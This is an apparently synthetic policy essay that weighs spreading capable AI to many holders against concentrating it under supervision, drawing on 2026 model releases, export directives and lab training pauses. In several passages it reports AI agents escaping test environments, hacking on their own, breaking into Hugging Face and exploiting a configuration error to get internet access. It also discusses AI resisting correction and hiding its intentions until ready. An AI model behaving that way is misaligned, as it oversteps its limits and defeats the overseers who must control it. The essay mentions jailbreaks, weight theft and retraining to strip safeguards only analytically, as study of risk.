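# Many Weaker Actors or a Few Controllable Ones: Diffusion as a Strategy for AI Safety

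## What it means to give up control in exchange for diffusion

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, diffusion means the spread of capable AI systems to many independent holders. Some people think the world is safer with many weaker actors whom nobody can control than with a few powerful ones under supervision. They disagree with a common approach to safety, which is to keep the strongest systems with a few companies or governments so that regulators can watch them and stop them if necessary.

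Two models announced in 2026 illustrate this choice. In the spring, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can build cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to organizations it trusted to defend software. Those organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills. Z.ai said it would hold the model back for two weeks of safety work and then let anyone download it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

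Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have similar hacking skills. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports their scores on Anthropic's tests. One test required a complete exploit (code that turns a software flaw into a working break-in) against the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. On another 100 tasks, which required seizing control of an open-source program as it ran, Mythos Preview scored 6 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent. Anthropic was grading a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3 highly in its own assessment twelve days earlier, calling it the most cyber-capable model available for download.

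The big difference between the two models is what their developers can do after someone misuses them. Anthropic could close the account of an approved organization that used Mythos Preview to attack a hospital. If someone used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 for the same attack, Z.ai would probably never find out, and could do nothing about it even if it did.

The strategy trades controllability for diffusion. Controllability is whether someone can observe, limit or reverse what happens with an AI system. Diffusion is how widely capable AI has spread among actors who make their own decisions about it. When control is concentrated, a few identifiable actors hold the frontier (the most capable systems in existence, including unreleased ones), and somebody can monitor those actors or tell them to stop. When diffusion is broad, many actors hold capable AI, and no one can supervise their use of it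 or revoke their access.

### Three kinds of control

"Controllable" covers at least three different things, and an arrangement can have one without the others.

Developers do not always control how their models behave. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers disclosed cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and hacking on their own. The developers of these systems were publicly known, and a government could have contacted them, but this did not stop the agents from escaping.

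A state may or may not control the developer. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it did so even though it thought the order was wrong. As far as Anthropic could tell, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

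In the same statement, Anthropic admits that it suspects no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The government therefore had firm control over a developer that had weaker control over its own model. Washington had no such control over Z.ai, which launched GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, that same month.

Finally, releases differ in whether anyone can withdraw them. Meta published models for download under a license that forbade military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts the allegation that Chinese military users used them anyway. American courts can give orders to Meta, an American company, but no such order would delete the copies other people have already downloaded.

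A developer that diffuses a model broadly can no longer withdraw it. The developer also loses much of its control over the model's behavior, because people who hold a copy can retrain it. Özcan and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt it to their own purposes. The state keeps its authority over the developer, but can now use it only to affect models the developer has not yet released.

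### Weaker than what?

The phrase "many weaker actors" is ambiguous. An actor can be weak in absolute terms, so that it can't do much damage however strong the others are, or weak relative to its rivals, so that they could beat it.

Suppose one company has AI of strength 100 and a thousand other groups have AI of strength 5. The company publishes something close to its best model, and the other groups rise to 90. The company has lost its dominance, because it was twenty times as strong as each group and is now only about 11% stronger. But it is no weaker in absolute terms, and the other groups are eighteen times as strong as before. If strength 50 is enough to cause a catastrophe, the number of actors who could cause one has risen from one to 1,001.

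Something like this happened with the two Z.ai models. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the test of seizing control of a running program, and GLM-5.3, announced two months later, scored 4 percent. A person who relied on downloads was behind the frontier all along (by 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, according to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute), but still went in one summer from having a tool that couldn't seize control to having one that sometimes could.

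Relative strength matters if the danger is that one company or government will overpower everybody else, but absolute strength matters for an attack on a water supply, because the attacker doesn't need to outmatch a frontier laboratory. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, June 2026) points out that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave power as concentrated as before. Diffusion as a safety strategy seems to need actors who are too weak to cause a global catastrophe on their own but strong enough together to restrain the strongest. It isn't obvious that any level of capability meets both conditions.

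### Four arrangements

The number of actors is separate from their controllability, so there are four combinations. In the table, "controllable" means that someone other than the user can supervise or stop the use of the AI.

| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Concentrated control. Mythos Preview in spring 2026: approved organizations only, with Anthropic able to cut them off and the US government able to give Anthropic orders. | An imagined case: a security ministry trains a frontier model in secret and answers to no court, parliament or foreign inspector. |
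| Many actors | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a public service for hundreds of millions of people, which one company switched off in a day. | Broad diffusion. GLM-5.3 after its release: anyone may download it, and nobody can take it back. |

Advocates of trading control for diffusion compare GLM-5.3's cell with Mythos Preview's, but they can easily switch to a different comparison without noticing. Defending open models by describing a tyrannical ministry shows that unaccountable power is bad, which few people deny, but it gives no argument against a few actors under working supervision. Defenders of concentration can make a similar mistake by assuming that supervision will last. They need to explain why it would, because the supervised few end up in the ministry's cell if oversight fails.

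Claude Fable 5 is an awkward case for both sides. Anthropic had limited its Mythos models to selected organizations before opening this one to everybody with extra safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Many people got to use a near-frontier system, and somebody could still turn it off. This achieves most of what diffusion is for if the aim is to let people do things with AI, such as repair their own software, but very little if the aim is a counterweight to concentrated power, because the few still decide who gets access. The customers who lost access on June 12 had no say. Asawa and Gonzalez reject the choice between a few private laboratories and unrestricted release, and argue for new public-interest institutions that would work at the frontier and share knowledge without always publishing their models.

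### How AI spreads

Hosted access leaves a developer the most control. The model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests, so the developer can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy hurt it with customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models best at building exploits.

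The dispute over diffusion centers on open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Özcan and colleagues distinguish this from fully open-source software. Developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can use and change the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Once outsiders have the model, no one can make them give up their copies. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts Mythos, a hosted model that Anthropic or a regulator could switch off, with a downloaded GLM-5.2, which runs without vendor involvement or usage logs.

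SecureWorld adds that GLM-5.2 runs on consumer-grade hardware, which is doubtful. Even GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. But people without good hardware could still use these models, because one person who has it can serve many others. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a black market in which third parties run open models on their own servers and rent them to attackers, much as criminals already trade in malware and stolen passwords. Such models would be hosted in the everyday sense, but the developer would not see how they were used, so "hosted access" here means access through the developer's own servers.

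A model can also spread through its answers. In distillation, someone sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a second model to give similar replies. This often produces a good imitation, without access to the original weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is right, hosting a model without releasing its weights doesn't reliably prevent copying, because any paying customer could use its answers to train another model.

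An intruder or disloyal employee who copies a model's weights has the whole model. The thief can retrain it to remove the safeguards built into the weights, and the safeguards on the developer's servers no longer apply. If the thief keeps the theft secret, it can add one more powerful, unsupervised actor without giving the public access to the model.

Published know-how is the slowest channel. Research papers and departing staff carry methods from one laboratory to another, and a competitor who knows that something works, and roughly how, can skip many dead ends but still has to pay for training. Asawa and Gonzalez observe that frontier training takes data, talent, infrastructure and computing power on a scale increasingly out of reach for most, so ideas alone enable hardly anyone except rich companies and states to compete.

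A developer decides whether to host a model or publish its weights, but others can distill or steal the model without the developer's permission. Some diffusion will therefore happen under any policy, and a government that chooses concentrated control can only slow it.

### Diffusion for other reasons

Most diffusion so far has had little to do with safety. At least seven Chinese developers now release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their reasons vary. In its launch statement for GLM-5.2, reposted in *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), Z.ai declared that frontier intelligence must remain open-source and accessible. It objected to AI being a privilege that others could revoke at any moment, and presented complete openness as its answer to outside blockade and restriction. This argument combines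 scientific openness with a good deal of national feeling. Profit was also a motive, since Z.ai offered the model first to subscribers of its paid coding plans. Z.ai did not argue in the statement that openness would make a catastrophe less likely.

National advantage is a motive for China and apparently for the United States too. Özcan and colleagues saw signs in 2025 that the White House wanted the country to lead in open-weight models.

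The safety argument for diffusion is different. Asawa and Gonzalez describe a camp that sees the consolidation of power around AI as itself the greatest existential risk, and open models as the counterweight. Only people who reason this way are accepting a loss of control in exchange for a safer world.

A published model does the same good and harm whatever the publisher's motive, so releases made for money are still evidence about the effects of diffusion, though poor evidence that anyone judged it safe. Motive does affect what a developer releases later. A developer that releases models to improve safety has a reason to stop if the evidence starts to show that diffusion is unsafe, and to withhold the capabilities that most help attackers. A developer seeking market share has little or no reason to do either.

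Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how it changes the total risk of catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting damage to civilization. That total includes every route to catastrophe, such as a company or government using frontier AI to seize power, a frontier system permanently escaping its developer, or a small group building a weapon with a downloaded model. Broad diffusion may well make the seizure of power less likely and the homemade weapon more likely. The trade is good only if it reduces the first risk by more than it raises the second, compared with concentrated control as companies and governments would actually practice it, including their failures.

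## The argument for diffusion, premise by premise

Anyone who gives up control to get diffusion has to believe several things at once. Six premises cover most of what advocates rely on:

1. A few holders of very powerful AI are a grave danger.
2. Control over those holders will fail, or someone will capture it.
3. Spreading AI keeps any one actor from dominating.
4. Defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.
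5. The harm that small actors can do stays survivable.
6. Restriction would not hold anyway.

The argument needs both premise 1 and premise 2, because a powerful company is much less frightening if a court can reliably stop it, and losing control of a company matters little if its AI can't do much. Premise 3 offers diffusion as the remedy. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to show that diffusion isn't worse than the problem it addresses.

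The argument depends on premise 5 more than it seems to. If no small actor, meaning an individual or group without the resources of a state or a large company, can cause a catastrophe, then giving small actors AI adds nothing to the risk of one, and diffusion is worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces the risk of domination. If a few small actors can cause a catastrophe, the advocate of diffusion has to compare probabilities, and "grave danger" is too vague for that.

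Premise 6 implies that diffusion will happen even if a government tries to restrict AI, though later and perhaps with less preparation, but it doesn't imply that diffusion is desirable. It is also hard to reconcile with premise 1, because if AI leaks out whatever anyone does, the few powerful holders won't stay few, and there is less reason to fear them. Both premises can still be true if restricted AI leaks to criminals and rich states but not to the public.

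### Checks and balances

One version of the argument holds that if AI, like political power, is divided among enough people, they will restrain one another. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way in 2015. In a June email to Elon Musk that year, Sam Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Their exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

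In its founding statement that December, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills, spread as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence a day later with the ending "as is possible safely". The statement on OpenAI's website no longer includes "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used their technology. Altman answered that people already keep Dr. Evil in check because most of them are good and they can act together. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single, vastly stronger AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. The exchange appears in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex.

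Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a similar answer to a fact checker in March 2016, according to the email archives. He said that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. This version of the argument depends on the holders of AI being roughly equal, since a thousand weak AIs wouldn't obviously restrain a strong one.

The founders did not plan to publish everything forever. In November 2015 Altman wanted bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016, after someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, replied by email that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever explained in the same email that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit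 from AI once it existed, and that sharing the science was a good strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

Sutskever's plan would spread the benefits of AI while withholding the technology. A company could do that with a public service like Claude Fable 5. But then nobody outside the company would have a comparable AI, and Altman's answer about Dr. Evil would no longer work.

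Howard (2023), a founder of the teaching organization fast.ai, made a more thorough case against restriction in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licenses, for developers of frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to stop people from holding the model and let them use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff keep full access, so they can retrain the model, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, and their advantage grows. Licensing adds a board that decides who may build the technology, and Howard thinks such a board could become the most powerful group in the world.

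Howard then argues that people would get around the restriction. Everyone who cares about money or power would want the full model. Some would steal it or bribe an employee, some would spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought it cost to train one, and others would get jobs in the companies and government departments that have access. Criminals and governments would end up with the full model, while the law-abiding public would have only a chatbot. Howard can therefore believe both that restriction concentrates power and that it fails. He adds that real enforcement would require surveillance of everybody's personal computers, because people can pool ordinary machines over the internet to train a model.

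Howard also supports premise 4 by arguing that if AI can identify a piece of infrastructure worth attacking, it can identify the same weak point for the people who want to protect it. He admits that finding a weak point isn't the same as fixing it. If benchtop DNA printers turned out to be able to make a dangerous pathogen, securing every printer would be a big job, but he thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting every computer in the world.

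The technology writer Ramez Naam contrasts two futures. In the "singleton" future, one extremely powerful AI keeps the world safe because trustworthy people happened to build it first. In the "plural" future, almost everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from people checking one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future, but argues that printing presses and cell phones brought those too and that most technologies have improved life overall. Naam also argues that over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. Naam therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict access.

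This argument treats premise 5 as true until shown otherwise, based on how technologies have turned out on average, but premise 5 is about the worst case. A commenter on Naam's essay made this point with the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam also considers only two futures, and leaves out one in which a few companies operate under effective supervision.

Some people who fear concentration don't want to give up control. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thought the real problem was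 the company's assumption that it had the right to decide. He proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, much like the public-interest institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez want. Someone who accepts only premises 1 and 2 could support this, because a commons wouldn't have to publish every dangerous model.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on whether restriction works than on who might rule the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders. They want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

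Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a model writing a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords. The harm comes from how the attacker combines many innocent steps, and the model has information about only one of them. The main defenses therefore have to be outside the model, such as in email filters and browsers, or in controls on the materials and equipment for biological weapons. These defenses help whichever model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI for finding software flaws tends to favor defenders, who can search their own systems first. If developers make their models useless for this work, defenders lose the tool, while determined attackers train their own.

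They think nonproliferation is infeasible because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce it. They also think it is brittle. If safety depends on a few companies securing a few models, one theft of weights or one failure of a model's safety training can undo it. When many applications rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And only researchers inside those companies can study the best models closely enough to make them safer.

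Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with them that AI was changing the economy slowly but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary limits on what companies can sell. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. A more extraordinary intervention needs a stronger justification.

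They then describe a dilemma for governments that want to restrict AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get around. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available AI trails the frontier by a few months at most. A mild policy accepts that gap, so the urgent job is to prepare for the day it closes. A stricter policy needs licenses, limits on open weights and even limits on hosted access, and these demands will escalate as AI improves. They cite as a warning the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it eventually abandoned. They write that if nonproliferation is the main defense, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could cause instability, and the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks".

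This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against restricting access at all. Even a restriction that failed after six months would give defenders six months to prepare. To recommend diffusion, Kapoor and Narayanan must also show that people who trust restriction won't use that time. They do argue this, because they think nonproliferation draws attention away from better defenses. But they also allow that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

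They also acknowledge the other weak point, which is that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government is not good at providing these. Restricting a few companies is easier because the president can do it alone. In this version of the argument, premises 4 and 5, that defenders keep up and that small attacks stay survivable, therefore depend on somebody paying for the defenses. Vitalik Buterin's "defensive acceleration", which favors building protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, depends on the same condition.

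### Freedom from authoritarian control

The third version concerns people threatened by their own government. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 Journal of Democracy essay by Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs a plan for a protest by morning. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company that can read them. Her government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may not even be able to sign up, because hosted models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank. Downloading a model avoids these problems.

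Gladstein's dissident needs privacy and a useful model, but she doesn't need to be as strong as the state. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents that activists want. The regime may have the same open models, but it would probably have AI without them, so open weights could still help the dissident more than the regime.

Privacy also prevents supervision. A hosted service that no one could monitor would protect both the dissident and a person asking for help with a nerve agent. Its developer could still shut the service down, but could no longer tell whom to cut off. The argument can leave this conflict unresolved if it is a claim about rights, because someone may think that the dissident's freedom is worth some extra danger to everyone else. But it depends on premise 5 as much as any other version does if it is a claim about safety.

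| Premise | Checks and balances | Resilience | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A few powerful holders are a grave danger | Needed | Helpful | Needed, at least where governments are hostile |
| 2. Control fails or someone captures it | Needed | Needed in part: safeguards fail | Needed: governments obtain users' questions |
| 3. Spreading AI prevents domination | Needed, with roughly equal holders | Not needed | Needed in part: dissidents must be able to resist |
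| 4. Defenders gain at least as much as attackers | Needed | Needed, but investment can help make it true | Needed for dissidents against the state |
| 5. Harm by small actors is survivable | Needed | Needed, but investment can help make it true | Needed only for a claim about safety |
| 6. Restriction would not hold | Needed only for Howard's account | Needed | Not needed |

### Alexander's reply to OpenAI

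Alexander published his essay six days after OpenAI's launch. It opens with a story in which some farsighted people of the 1920s worry that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T engine parts, and send the instructions to every household. But a small mistake in building the bomb blows up half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed.

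Altman's answer to Levy relied on most people being good, but good people can be careless, and Alexander thinks carelessness is a greater danger than evil. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he has less work to do, so the hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the unfinished design, skip the testing and switch it on. Diffusion therefore lets the most careless person with the design determine how soon it is used.

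Alexander also identified two assumptions that OpenAI's founders had not stated. One was that progress would be slow enough for many AIs of similar strength to exist at the same time. Alexander thought there might be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human level in perhaps a month. It took millions of years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons, which suggested to him that the last steps are short. A hard takeoff would leave no time for different people's AIs to balance one another.

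The founders also assumed that whoever has an AI can use it. Alexander doubted this for any AI powerful enough to be frightening. Programs rarely do what their authors want on the first try, and an AI more powerful than its makers might prevent them from correcting it. If Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, Alexander would be relieved, because it would mean somebody had solved the control problem.

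Alexander then attacks premise 1. He answers the fear that one company will dominate by noting that people once feared the same of Microsoft, and competitors overtook it. He answers the fear of inequality by noting that software costs almost nothing to copy. If a company grows too strong, the government can break it up. The company could escape this only if its AI became more powerful than the US military before anyone noticed, but that would be a hard takeoff, in which case nobody should be giving the research to malicious actors. He adds that even a world run by Google would be much better than extinction.

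The part about government works only if the government is a neutral enforcer. When the dangerous actor is a government with its own AI, or a company that has captured the government, nobody is left to restrain it. Alexander's objection is harder to answer. He grants that openness makes sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, so a defender of diffusion has to explain why both conditions hold, or why diffusion is still safer if they don't.

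Hibbard (2016) gave one early answer in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing, which would keep it out of reach of a lone Dr. Amoral. Alexander has since moved toward a similar view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as neutral. He explains that the early critics, himself included, pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a frontier laboratory. He says that people who download a model today can use it but can't push the frontier forward, and that closed models are about six months ahead, which can give warning of what is coming.

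On misuse, Alexander now recommends waiting. He expects the first AI-assisted attacks to be small, because most bioterrorists are incompetent and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects the government to panic after a small disaster and ban open weights. He concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so a large attack might become possible before any small one happens. The plan also depends on a ban still being useful after the models are released. Alexander would not wait in the same way for signs of an AI takeover, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

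### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separates the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. Most advocates of diffusion are talking about the political problem, and Bostrom mainly worries that their solution makes the control problem worse.

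Openness makes the race closer by removing many of the differences between competitors. Suppose a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind. A safeguard that makes an AI a hundred times slower poses the same problem. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

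Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits, but he thinks whether it favors the many over the few depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms but computing power is scarce, influence goes to whoever can afford the computers, which roughly means the people and governments that are already rich and powerful. If computing power is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, openness helps small groups. A group working in secret has to make every discovery itself, so its chances of success rise faster than in proportion to its size, whereas in open development it needs only the last idea, so its chances rise roughly in proportion.

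Suppose, for illustration, that a group's chance of finding the last idea in secret development is proportional to the square of its size. A group of 10 then has one ten-thousandth of the chance of a group of 1,000. In open development, where the chance is proportional to size, it has one hundredth. Openness therefore makes the small group's relative chance a hundred times better. If the last idea sets off very rapid improvement in AI, those ten people could end up controlling the future, and spreading AI would then defeat the purpose of premise 3.

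Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check for humanity's benefit. Modern humans competed with one another while they shared the planet with other hominid species, and that competition did little to protect the other species. AIs that descend from the same published code may share a flaw. They might also interact unexpectedly, as simple trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Bostrom describes a better outcome in which AIs with different goals compete for human customers as companies do, but he thinks it may need a state strong enough to police them. Without one, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which could only hope to side with a winning power.

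Premise 4 might fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's policy. Some future technology could be easy to attack with and very hard to defend against. Bostrom's example is an engineered microorganism that wrecks the natural environment. If there are many independent actors, he expects one of them to release it eventually, a worry he later developed into his "vulnerable world hypothesis". He would therefore like the world to have some way of making binding decisions together, which he calls a singleton. He uses the term more broadly than Naam does. Bostrom's singleton could be a world government answerable to billions of people, so someone can oppose rule by a small group without opposing a singleton.

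Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders may notice dangers that a laboratory's staff have talked themselves out of seeing, and he thinks sharing safety techniques is good almost without qualification. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had likewise asked which aspects of AI research to open and which to close. A project could also start open and close later, as Sutskever had suggested in his email. Bostrom objects that a developer who can reverse the policy has not committed to sharing advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to favor openness. The developer could reassure people who fear a monopoly only by giving up the option to close, which is what reassures people who fear an accident.

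### What changes if AI becomes superintelligent

Advocates of diffusion disagree about whether AI will become far more capable than people. Altman told Levy in 2015 that he expected it to surpass human intelligence. Howard chooses to address the case where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, but he still treats it as a tool, arguing that models only calculate numbers and can't cause harm until somebody uses them. His argument may hold for a very powerful tool, but it applies much less to an AI that pursues aims its user never gave it. Naam regards runaway AI as hypothetical and would need extremely strong evidence before restricting access because of it.

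Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they distinguish capability from power. They argue that an AI becomes dangerous when people let it control important things, and that organizations can limit this control with audits, restricted permissions and automatic shutoffs. They also expect companies to insist on such limits, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This incentive gives more reason to trust a bank than an individual who downloads a model to experiment with it.

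The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast behind this argument. The group expects AI to start improving itself in the next 2 to 10 years, in a loop that ends with systems so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments about what AI can't do no longer apply. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether "normal" is the right word for machines that Narayanan expects to gradually take over large parts of human work. If only this second objection is right, the word is wrong but society may still have decades to build its defenses. If the AI Futures Project is right, society doesn't have decades, and the small actors in premise 5 include anyone who can start an AI that nobody can stop.

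Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that fostering open-source AI could risk unleashing a superintelligence beyond anyone's control, and that nonproliferation would look appealing, possibly even necessary, to someone who expected one. They think nonproliferation could make matters worse even then, because it leads developers to build more autonomous systems with more access to people's data. They advise pursuing open releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Since nobody can recall a published model, this advice works only if warning signs appear before someone publishes one that is too dangerous to release.

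## Concentrated control: what it allows and how it fails

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still reverse its decisions about that model. OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in the second half of 2026, and their pauses are some of the best evidence on premise 2, that control over a few powerful holders will fail. Premise 1, that such holders are a grave danger, rests more on forecasts, because no company has yet used AI to take over a country.

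### What few holders make possible

Inspectors can work inside a handful of companies, but nobody could send them to everyone who has downloaded a model such as GLM-5.3. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine how its models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication of the findings. Anthropic also works with embedded evaluators, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should make every frontier company give such evaluators about as much access as its own employees have.

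A handful of companies can also try to agree on a pace of development. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though consensus might be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On September 12, Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea, according to the Beijing News column *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (Luo [罗], 2026). But each company that then paused decided to do so on its own.

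The third advantage is that a few companies can stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it paused because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

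OpenAI began a broader pause on September 20, after monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarizes the company's November document *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

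On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic, with no accident prompting it, had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did this eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). New shareholders gave the company an obvious reason not to slow down, so the delay is some evidence that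 a powerful AI developer will slow down for safety despite commercial pressure.

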